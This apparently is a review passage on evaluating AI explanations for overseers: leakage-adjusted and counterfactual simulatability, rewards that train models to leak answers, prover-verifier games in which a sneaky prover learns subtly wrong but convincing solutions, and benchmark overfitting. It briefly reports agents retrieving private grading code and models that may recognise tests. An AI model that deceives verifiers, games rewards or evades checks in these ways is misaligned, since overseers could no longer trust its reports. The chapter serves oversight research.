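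Experts can learn subtler things this way. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any person. They searched its internal activity for patterns that accounted for its plans, and discarded any that also appeared in human games. They also checked that another AI system with no prior knowledge of each remaining idea could learn it and use it on a task. They then turned the ideas into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters.

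In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. The four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles of this kind, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were tested again. All of them found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. The explanation was only a set of example moves, without words, and the players had to work out the idea for themselves.

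Four people are a small sample, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate learning an idea from getting used to a type of puzzle. Another limitation is that the score measured agreement with AlphaZero. In chess, that is a good proxy for being right because AlphaZero is much stronger than its students, but an engineer cannot assume that agreeing with a coding agent means being right.

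### Measuring leakage directly

Sometimes evaluators need an assisted test, because the overseer will have explanations at work. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for that situation. A simulator, which is a person or model that tries to predict another model's answer, makes three predictions for each case. One uses only the case, one uses only the explanation, and one uses both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the gain from explanations separately for leaking and non-leaking cases, and average the two:

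adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

The gain is the simulator's accuracy with the case and explanation minus its accuracy with the case alone. Suppose 90 of 100 descriptions leak the answer. On those 90, the simulator is right 60 times from the code alone and 90 times with the description, a gain of 33 points. On the other ten, it is right six times from the code alone and four times with the description, a loss of 20 points. The plain gain over all 100 cases is 28 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (33 − 20) ÷ 2, or about 7. The plain gain is high because most of the descriptions reveal the answer, while those that don't reveal it make the simulator less accurate.

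The correction reversed the ranking of human and model explanations on multiple-choice questions about common sense. A simulator predicted 90.1 per cent of the answers when given human-written explanations and 92.3 per cent when given one model's explanations. The adjusted score was 14.7 points for the human explanations and −1.3 for the model's, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Hase and colleagues accept that an explanation may leak the answer, provided it also contributes something else. By their estimate, about 85 per cent of the human explanations for these questions leaked, as did about 97 per cent in a second dataset, because people who justify an answer usually mention it. But when crowdworkers rated the explanations for quality, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

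Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging over two groups solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, that one case determines half of the score. The gain within the leaking group also includes whatever the simulator gained from the leak itself. A low adjusted score is therefore good evidence that explanations are uninformative, but a high one does not prove that they are informative.

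In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoid the difficulty by asking readers to use the explanation to predict the model's answer to a different, related case, a measure called counterfactual simulatability. In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries seldom eat pork. Readers would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too. When asked, GPT-4 said the opposite, so its explanation was plausible but gave readers a false picture of the model.

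The method scores explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of related questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's actual answer, excluding questions the explanation implies nothing about. Generality measures how varied the remaining questions are, because an explanation can be precise while covering very little. On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02).

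As a check, Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it defend the wrong answer instead. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Neighbouring cases can therefore expose explanations written to support a false answer, even if they look convincing on their own. But this works only if the model behaves differently elsewhere. A model that applied the same false principle everywhere would score perfectly, because the measure compares the explanation with the model's behaviour, not with the truth.

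### Shortcuts for model overseers

Collecting predictions from people is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. Chen and colleagues did so for part of their work, after finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But a language model may predict well from its own knowledge, without using the explanations at all.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem by repeating and extending ConSim, a 2025 automated protocol. The classifiers they studied sorted film reviews, news articles, short biographies and emotional messages into categories. A language model, acting as the overseer, predicted a classifier's output on 20 new texts. It could first receive examples of the classifier's outputs and one of three kinds of explanation: concepts the classifier appeared to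 use, highlighted words, or written rationales. It never saw explanations of the 20 new texts, so this was a transfer test.

The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. An overseer that ignored the classifier and always gave the true category would therefore score 0.5. On several datasets, overseers scored above 0.7 with only a description of the task and the names of the categories, and no examples or explanations. Matching every correct output would account for 0.5, so a score of 0.7 means the overseer also reproduced at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. The most likely reason is that both models make the same mistakes on ambiguous texts.

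This left little for the explanations to add. Three of the four overseers averaged between 0.64 and 0.68 across the prompts. Concept explanations generally improved their scores by only one to three points. Highlighted words made a significant difference to just one of the three, and written rationales did not reliably help any of them. The fourth and weakest overseer, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations.

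Poché and colleagues suspect that the overseers mainly solved the classification task themselves and adjusted their answers only slightly in response to the explanations. Several findings fit this idea:

- Whatever the overseers had been shown, they gave the same prediction 77 to 90 per cent of the time.
- For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as concepts that counted against it. Both methods scored 0.712.
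- On one set of film reviews, overseers with no examples or explanations gave the true category more than 90 per cent of the time. Across all the prompts, they matched the classifier on only 45 to 53 per cent of these reviews.
- Telling the overseer explicitly to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

The overseers may still have used the explanations. The gains were clearest for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge was less useful.

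ConSim blocks this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1. The overseer can no longer answer from general knowledge and has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. But explanations can now leak the category names. To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose only "concept" for each category was the category's name. It might associate Class_0 with "surgeon", which reveals what the label stands for but nothing about how the classifier decides.

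With the real category names visible, this baseline was no better than giving no explanation (a difference of 0.002). Anonymous labels were meant to force overseers to use the explanations, but they rewarded the least informative ones. With these labels, the baseline beat every real explanation method in the comparison, scoring 0.022 above the best of them and 0.138 above no explanation. Removing the category names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms and related words give away the same information.

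The researchers recommend testing mostly on cases the classifier gets wrong and including a baseline that only leaks the labels. They also advise using several overseers, preferably capable ones, and reporting each one's results separately. Evaluators should repeat the test often enough to get stable estimates, and report how large an effect is as well as whether it is significant. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that a model cannot solve them from what it already knows.

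For pull requests, this would mean avoiding famous bugs that are probably in the model's training data, and checking that real descriptions do better than a one-word verdict. The overseers in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also get more answers right without them.

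### When the score becomes a training reward

Leakage is more dangerous in training, where giving away the answer is often the easiest way to earn the reward. Hase and colleagues tried to prevent this with a reward that rose when a simulator could predict the answer from the case and explanation together, and fell when it could predict the answer from the explanation alone. In one setting, the share of leaking explanations dropped from 86 to 75 per cent. But only one of the four comparisons using their more stable training method showed a statistically significant change in the adjusted score.

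A later system uses a different penalty. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to explain solutions to mathematics and coding problems. This teacher receives both the problem and its correct solution, and has to write the reasoning that connects them. A second model, the student, then reads the problem and the explanation. The reward has two parts:

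reward = *r*<sup>SS</sup> − *λr*<sup>KL</sup>

The first term, *r*<sup>SS</sup>, is the average log probability that the student assigns to the tokens of the correct solution after reading the explanation. On its own, this term would reward leakage, because the easiest way to raise the solution's probability is to copy the solution into the explanation.

The second term, *r*<sup>KL</sup>, penalises steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer. For every token in the explanation, it compares the predictions of the teacher, which has seen the solution, with those of the student, which has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of the log ratio between the two sets of probabilities.

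For the problem 17 × 24, an explanation might open with "408", a token to which the teacher may have given a probability of 0.9 and the student only 0.001. The logarithm of the ratio is ln 900, or about 6.8. If the explanation opens by working out 17 × 20, the probabilities may be 0.6 and 0.3, and the logarithm is about 0.7. The penalty is therefore smaller for steps that the student could have taken, or at least could follow. In the experiments *λ* was 3. Both terms also gave a small extra weight to the single worst token, so that the teacher could not dilute the effect of one baffling leap by adding many easy steps.

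Cetin and colleagues tested whether the explanations taught anything by training new students on them and then giving those students unfamiliar problems without explanations. The table shows average scores over three sets of hard mathematics and science questions.

| Explanations used to train the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost 100 times larger than the teacher | 46.6% |
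| Teacher trained with the full reward | 49.5% |
| Teacher trained without the extra weight on the worst token | 47.4% |
| Teacher trained without *r*<sup>KL</sup> | 34.1% |

Without the second term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, as the researchers had feared. Its explanations suited the student's immediate task perfectly but left new students worse at solving problems than if they had had no training. This is the strongest evidence so far that the difference between the two kinds of test matters in practice.

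The full reward also predicted how well students would learn. Before the main training, the teacher wrote 16 explanations of every problem, and the researchers sorted these into 16 sets by reward. The higher a set's reward, the better the students trained on it tended to do, with a correlation above 0.89. A reward calculated with the explanation available can therefore help predict later learning, provided that part of the reward discourages giving away the answer.

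All the students were language models, so nobody knows whether people would learn more from these explanations. The researchers also did not test wrong solutions. The teacher always received a correct solution, and the reward depends on the truth only through that solution. If someone supplied a wrong one, the same reward would favour an explanation that led the student to it in small, natural-looking steps, which is the kind an overseer would find hardest to catch.

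A related reward applies to vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a model to predict which of two generated images people would prefer. The model, called the reasoner, writes out its reasoning and then makes a choice. They noticed that the reasoning sometimes pointed to one image and the choice to the other. They therefore passed the reasoning, without the final answer, to a frozen model called the listener, and rewarded the reasoner according to the listener's confidence in the correct image:

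reward = *r*<sub>format</sub> + 0.5 × *r*<sub>correct</sub> + 0.5 × max(0, *p* − 0.5)

The first term is 1 if the output has the required format, and the second is 1 if the reasoner chose the correct image. The listener gives the correct image a probability of *p*. A well-formatted, correct answer earns 1.5 if its reasoning leaves *p* at or below 50 per cent, and 1.65 if it brings *p* to 80 per cent. Persuading the listener of the wrong image earns nothing extra.

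The effects were modest but in the intended direction. On images from newer generators than those in the training data, accuracy was 76 per cent with the listener reward and 72 per cent without it. The share of answers that contradicted the model's reasoning fell from 10.1 to 8.3 per cent. Gambashidze and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with a fixed sentence saying that the model had finished thinking. Accuracy hardly changed for the model trained without the listener reward (73 per cent) but fell to 70 per cent for the listener-trained model, which had apparently come to need its reasoning to answer correctly.

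Even with the final answer cut off, the reasoning can state which image is better a sentence earlier, and the reward does not penalize this. The listener also appears to be the model the reasoner was trained from, so it is less independent of the reasoner than its name suggests. The researchers did not test the reasoning on people or a second listener, either of which could have shown whether it was informative or merely suited to this listener.

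They had also found that wrong answers were more common when the listener and the reasoner disagreed, so disagreement would be a useful warning for an overseer. They did not report whether disagreement still predicted wrong answers after the reasoner was rewarded for convincing the listener. Neither team trained an explainer to defend wrong answers to test whether the student or listener could resist it, as researchers do in prover-verifier training.

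## Can training against a checker make explanations easier to judge?

Prover-verifier training pits an explainer, the prover, against a judge, the verifier, which is usually a much smaller model. The prover practises defending wrong answers so that the verifier can learn to reject them. Unlike a frozen judge, the verifier keeps learning from problems with known answers, so a trick that fools it in one round should fail in the next. If this works, the prover will eventually do best by writing correct solutions that are easy to check.

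The idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a weak but trustworthy verifier checks the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a game between neural networks. In one small experiment, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, and the prover was rewarded when the verifier answered "yes", whatever the image showed. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of a plus sign or, if there was none, of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier examined that patch and rejected the imitations. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

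A good verifier is complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it that the answer is "yes" when the right answer is "no". A perfectly sound verifier therefore has a false acceptance rate of zero, even against a prover trying to raise it.

Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any pattern in the messages that separates "yes" cases from "no" cases, so a prover that always wants a "yes" does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the case, its best choice is a rule that only true claims can satisfy, and the prover's best response is to supply a real proof whenever one exists.

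### What happens in each round

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large test with language models. The test used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. The prover wrote a step-by-step solution, and the verifier scored how likely it was to be correct. In the main run, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

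They adapted the two properties to this task. Let *h*(*x*) be the helpful prover's solution to problem *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the solution of any other prover from the same model family, and let *v* be the verifier's verdict (1 to accept, 0 to reject):

- Completeness: for every *x*, *h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every *x* and every *s*, if *s*(*x*) is wrong, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

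Real networks satisfy these conditions only approximately. To get closer to them, the researchers repeated the following steps:

1. They trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, written by the original prover and by the provers from earlier rounds. It learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones to the same problem.
2. They froze the verifier and trained the prover against it. The prompt randomly assigned the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. The helpful prover earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convincing, and the sneaky prover for solutions that were wrong and convincing.
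3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting points and began the next round.

The reward depends on *V*′, which is the verifier's score minus the average score of all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role, including this one. A solution fits its role if it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role.

- If *V*′ > 0 and the solution fits the role, the reward is *V*′.
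- If *V*′ > 0 and the solution does not fit the role, the reward is −*V*′.
- If *V*′ ≤ 0, the reward is −1.

The table applies this rule to four invented solutions with an average score of 1.

| Solution | Verifier's score | *V*′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Correct | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

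The main reward penalises the helpful prover for the third solution, even though it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put fitting the role first, but the helpful and sneaky provers then developed recognisably different styles, and a verifier can do well by recognising the style without checking any mathematics. Under the main reward, a small classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last round.

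The prover and the verifier trained on separate halves of the problems. If they had shared problems, the verifier could have memorised the answers and rejected wrong solutions by checking only the final answer. The prover would then have gained little by making its steps clear, and the verifier's scores would have poorly predicted its performance on new problems.

### How well people judged the solutions

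For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover on correctness alone. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways within one answer. Later, its solutions became largely unintelligible, even though the final answers were still right.

For OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors judged solutions from the different provers, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and got no feedback. Together they made nearly 16,000 judgements. They made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions optimised for correctness alone as on less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, their accuracy rose over the rounds and they needed less time. By the end they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original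 model, which solved far fewer problems.

Half the solutions were wrong, so the contractors could not have improved just by accepting more. But the wrong solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes, which nobody had trained it to hide. The correctness-only prover wrote long solutions, and the contractors may have made some of their errors because they had only 45 seconds to read each one. An engineer with an hour to review a change might be less affected by length.

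The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In the first rounds, its solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. By round 3, one solution to a problem about painting 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon contained a single division error. The result was given as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons to buy from three to four, and every later step followed correctly from that. When GPT-4 rated the solutions piece by piece, the average piece became more valid over the rounds, but the worst piece remained bad.

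People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, but this result comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part, with a minute per solution, and they saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice could have raised their accuracy in later rounds and fatigue could have lowered it, so the measured size of the decline is unreliable.

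If the decline is real, it is a serious limitation, because the training could make people easier to fool even as the verifier becomes harder to fool. The verifier is trained on labelled examples of each new trick, but human reviewers are not. An engineer would benefit if the coding agent behaved like the helpful prover, but would be worse off than before if it behaved like the sneaky one.

The verifier did become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues used three different rewards to train new sneaky provers to attack it, and these attackers generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Within the limit of 8,000 training steps, none of them beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power after the first round. Two could still beat the main verifier, which was ten times smaller, until round 4.

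A bigger verifier was not always better. Training went similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were barely readable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were again hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Poor tuning could also explain both failures. Nobody knows where a human reviewer would fall on this scale, so it is hard to choose a verifier that stands in well for one.

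### The legibility tax

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the prover trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the original accuracies at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other. A developer would be reluctant to give up that much accuracy, especially if competitors did not.

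Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to turn its working into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver on correctness alone and froze it. Then they trained a translator, which sees the problem and rewrites the solver's working. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

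On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the faithful translator 56.9 per cent, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A prover trained with a version of the older method was right only 22.3 per cent of the time, and the base model 9.6 per cent.

The comparison with the older method is less clear than it looks because Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI, and their rerun also changed the verifier's training, the reward and the learning algorithm. The rerun found a gap of nearly 35 points, compared with about 20 in the original. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor accuracy.

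The translator's high accuracy is also close to guaranteed, because its instructions include the solver's final answer and its reward depends on repeating it. Whether the translation is easier to check matters more, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples shows why that may not be enough. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126 and then gives the answer as 168, leaving out the addition that would show a reader it is right. The sneaky translator's solution is almost the same up to the last line, where it gives the answer as 126.

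Another difficulty is that the faithful translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was on 43 per cent of the test problems. In the formal version of the game, the translator should then defend the wrong answer as convincingly as it can. In training, Kim and Lee reversed the reward for above-average scores in these cases, so that a more convincing defence received a lower reward. But they kept a fixed penalty of −2 for below-average scores, which is worse than anything an above-average defence could receive. The translator therefore still got the highest reward by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average.

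Other experiments suggest that legibility and accuracy often diverge but don't have to. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only correct answers. They removed the final answer from the model's reasoning and gave the rest to a verifier, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the verifier gave the same answer both times. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks but generally rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

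When the researchers added sufficiency to the reward, sufficiency improved and accuracy stayed about the same. The model could have raised sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when they removed paraphrases of the question. However, their reward has no sneaky role, and a clear argument for a wrong answer also earns the sufficiency bonus. The reward makes reasoning easier to follow but doesn't teach the verifier to resist deception.

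The same tension appears among finished models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models parts of the reasoning from 12 open models and recorded how often they could then solve the problem. More accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39), and the most accurate model ranked second to last in helpfulness. But the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, helped the most, so strong models can write reasoning that weaker ones can use.

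### Harder tasks

Checking code is closer to the engineer's job than checking grade-school mathematics. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) took human solutions to programming problems and had a model insert subtle bugs into some of them. The prover, GPT-4o, and the verifier, GPT-4o mini, exchanged messages about whether a program was correct. Hammond and Adam-Day trained both models over eight rounds. They also proved that Kirchner's format, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, has theoretical weaknesses that a longer exchange can avoid.

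The two best formats let the verifier ask questions. One had a single prover, and the other had two provers that could not communicate with each other. They improved accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone. Part of that advantage came from a weak baseline, because the lone verifier had learned to reject too much. A change to the training made the lone verifier much more accurate but had little effect on the average accuracy of the interactive formats. It also improved every format in the worst cases, where a verifier is wrong about the same program on every attempt. Those cases matter for oversight because asking the verifier again does not expose the error.

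Capable verifiers can resist some deception without special training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to convince a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, of deliberately wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted 6.1 per cent of them, or 9.1 per cent when Sonnet was told that its verifier was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. These rates cover only two prompted strategies, and a prover trained against Haiku would probably deceive it more often.

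### From model checkers to people

None of these later experiments tested whether people could judge the trained explanations better. The evidence that training against a small verifier also makes explanations easier for people to judge therefore still comes mainly from Kirchner's contractors. It is encouraging that their judgements improved even though they played no part in the training. But grade-school solutions are short and fairly standard, so whatever helps a small model follow them may also help a hurried person. That is less likely for a 2,000-line code change, which a model can read in seconds but an engineer cannot.

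In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students and three language models whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct, with or without the solution that led to them. When the models had to answer immediately, seeing the solution raised their accuracy from 55.0 to 84.8 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 83.6 to 80.9 per cent. That difference is about four judgements out of 152 and may be chance, but the students showed no sign of the models' large gain. They could already work out most of the answers themselves. Models that could reason first also gained much less, rising from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent. A solution that helps a weak verifier may therefore add nothing for a person who is better at the task, and a developer who trains only against the verifier would not notice.

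The method also depends on known answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that the verifiers in these games learn from ground-truth labels. The prover's reward needs them too, since it depends on whether the solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues could add 100,000 generated problems to their dataset because the answer to a grade-school math problem is a number that a program can check. To train a coding agent to write checkable descriptions this way, a developer would need thousands of changes with planted or previously discovered bugs. The verifier would still have no labelled examples of the kinds of bug that nobody had thought to include.

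## Do hidden or rotating test cases stop the gaming?

Known-answer cases take a lot of work to make, so evaluators will want to reuse them. A coding agent's score on them can then rise without its descriptions improving. The agent may have memorised the cases from its training data. Its developers may have overfitted to them by trying many versions and keeping the one that scored best. Or the agent may recognise which changes are tests and describe only those honestly.

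Secrecy mainly helps against memorisation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that fixed public benchmarks often suffer from contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing a few sample questions and keeping the rest private, as in *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation in several languages. But testing a model means sending it the questions, and some providers receive the private *M-GATE* questions under their standard terms. Secrecy also depends on computer security. In incidents in 2026, AI agents retrieved grading code that developers had meant to keep private.

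### Scoring the same cases many times

Overfitting can happen even if the cases stay secret, because every score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose 1,000 people judge 200 pull requests by tossing a coin. They will be right half the time on average, but the luckiest will do much better. If *k* people guess on *n* yes-or-no cases, the best guesser's expected lead over chance is at most:

√(ln *k* ÷ 2*n*) = √(6.91 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.13

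The best of the 1,000 can therefore appear up to about 13 points above chance. This limit follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its true value. The typical gap is slightly smaller, at about 11.5 points, so the best guesser would usually score 61 or 62 per cent and then drop back to 50 per cent on new cases.

A developer who tries 1,000 versions of a coding agent on the same 200 cases and reports the best score makes the same mistake. The inflation will usually be smaller, since versions of one agent tend to make similar errors. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this inflation for real leaderboards. In its snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2 per cent, of which an estimated 0.9 points was luck. The record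 rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points. Keeping the benchmark private would not help, because the bias comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores.

Repeated scoring does more damage when developers use each score to decide what to try next. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that needs only the scores. In the coin-tossing example, the attacker would keep the 500 or so guessers who scored above 50 per cent and take their majority vote on each case. Each guesser is only slightly better than chance on these 200 cases, but their errors are independent, so the vote would be right on about 90 per cent of these cases and only half of any new ones. The lead from this attack grows with √(*k* ÷ *n*), much faster than the √(ln *k* ÷ *n*) from picking the luckiest guesser.

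An honest analyst can do something similar by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 held-out records and 10,000 possible predictors. The labels were random, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. The analyst kept only predictors that seemed to work on both sets, which looks like a sensible precaution, and combined the best 500. The combination scored over 63 per cent on the held-out records.

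### Releasing less information

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what developers learn from each submission. The evaluator chooses a step size and publishes a new score only if it beats the best published score by more than one step. Suppose the step is five points and the best published score is 70 per cent. If the next version scores 73, the evaluator publishes 70 again. If it scores 76, the evaluator rounds to the nearest step and publishes 75. Most submissions therefore reveal almost nothing, and with five-point steps the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many versions the developers try.

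Blum and Hardt proved that the published best score stays close to the true one whatever strategy the developers use. The error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)<sup>1/3</sup> for *k* submissions and *n* cases. This bound barely grows with the number of submissions, but it is weak for small test sets. By their formula, guaranteeing an error below ten points over 1,000 submissions takes more than 40,000 cases, and few teams could plant that many bugs.

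The Ladder does much better in practice than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt ran their attack against a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, and the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce for the best of the random guesses. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real competition through the Ladder and got almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports an attack that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds randomness to the mechanism and proves a somewhat better error rate.

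The drawback is that the Ladder can hide small improvements. One version sets its step size automatically and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions being compared. If two versions of a coding agent lead to different results on a fifth of 200 cases, that standard error is about 3.2 points. A developer whose change raised the score by two points would see the same published score as before.

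In Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, the developers have their own set of cases, which they can study freely, and the evaluator has a hidden set. When the developers ask how good a version is, the evaluator compares that version's scores on the two sets. If the scores roughly agree, the evaluator returns the developers' own score, so they learn only that they have not overfitted. Otherwise, the evaluator returns the hidden score with random noise added. After a fixed number of such disagreements, the evaluator retires the hidden set.

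With this method, the number of questions the developers can ask grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that they don't overfit too often. In the random-label simulation, it prevented the false 63 per cent result. But its answers could be off by about four points, almost as much as the five-point improvement that evaluators might be looking for. Even then, the simulation used looser settings than the proof requires.

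Both remedies protect the tests that developers use to choose between versions. They do much less for a reward that training maximises directly, because a training algorithm needs a new score at every update and would learn little from a repeated one.

Hidden test cases also protect less against gaming when evaluators publish several measures. A score for explanations will probably include at least accuracy, the false acceptance rate and the time taken. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting of the measures, and each new best reveals something about the hidden cases. If the number of measures is fixed, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of measures also grows with that logarithm, the test set may have to grow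 with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

The experiment used four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. A simulated attacker submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each prompt, then combined the rules by majority vote. The combined rule took an undeserved first place in 49 per cent of trials when the attacker could see only new records in the overall score, and in 95 per cent when it could see the detailed results of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every criterion.

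Ordinary development seems much safer than these attacks suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 machine learning competitions on Kaggle and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves. But Allouah and Duchi doubt that this protection extends to benchmarks with many measures. It is also less reassuring for an explainer in training, since reinforcement learning responds to tiny differences in reward that a person would ignore.

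### Replacing the cases

Rotation means retiring cases after some number of uses and scoring the explainer on new ones. Memorised answers then no longer help, nor does anything developers have learned about the old set through repeated scoring. *LLM Olympiad* proposes a strict form of rotation.

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) suggests that developers submit a finished system before anyone outside the organising team sees the tasks. Each developer would submit only one system, so they couldn't enter many and report only the luckiest score. New questions alone don't prevent this. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from anonymous models, the questions change constantly, yet some companies tested up to 27 private variants and disclosed only the best. The drawback of a one-off exam is that developers get no feedback until the work is finished.

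Rotation creates a difficulty of its own, because a score can change just because the new cases are easier or harder. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates the two effects. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as:

*P*(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the case's difficulty. Suppose an engineer with the agent's descriptions has an ability of 1. The engineer will be right 73 per cent of the time on cases with a difficulty of 0, and 62 per cent of the time on cases with a difficulty of 0.5. An evaluator who switched from the first batch to the second without checking their difficulty would conclude that the descriptions had become much worse.

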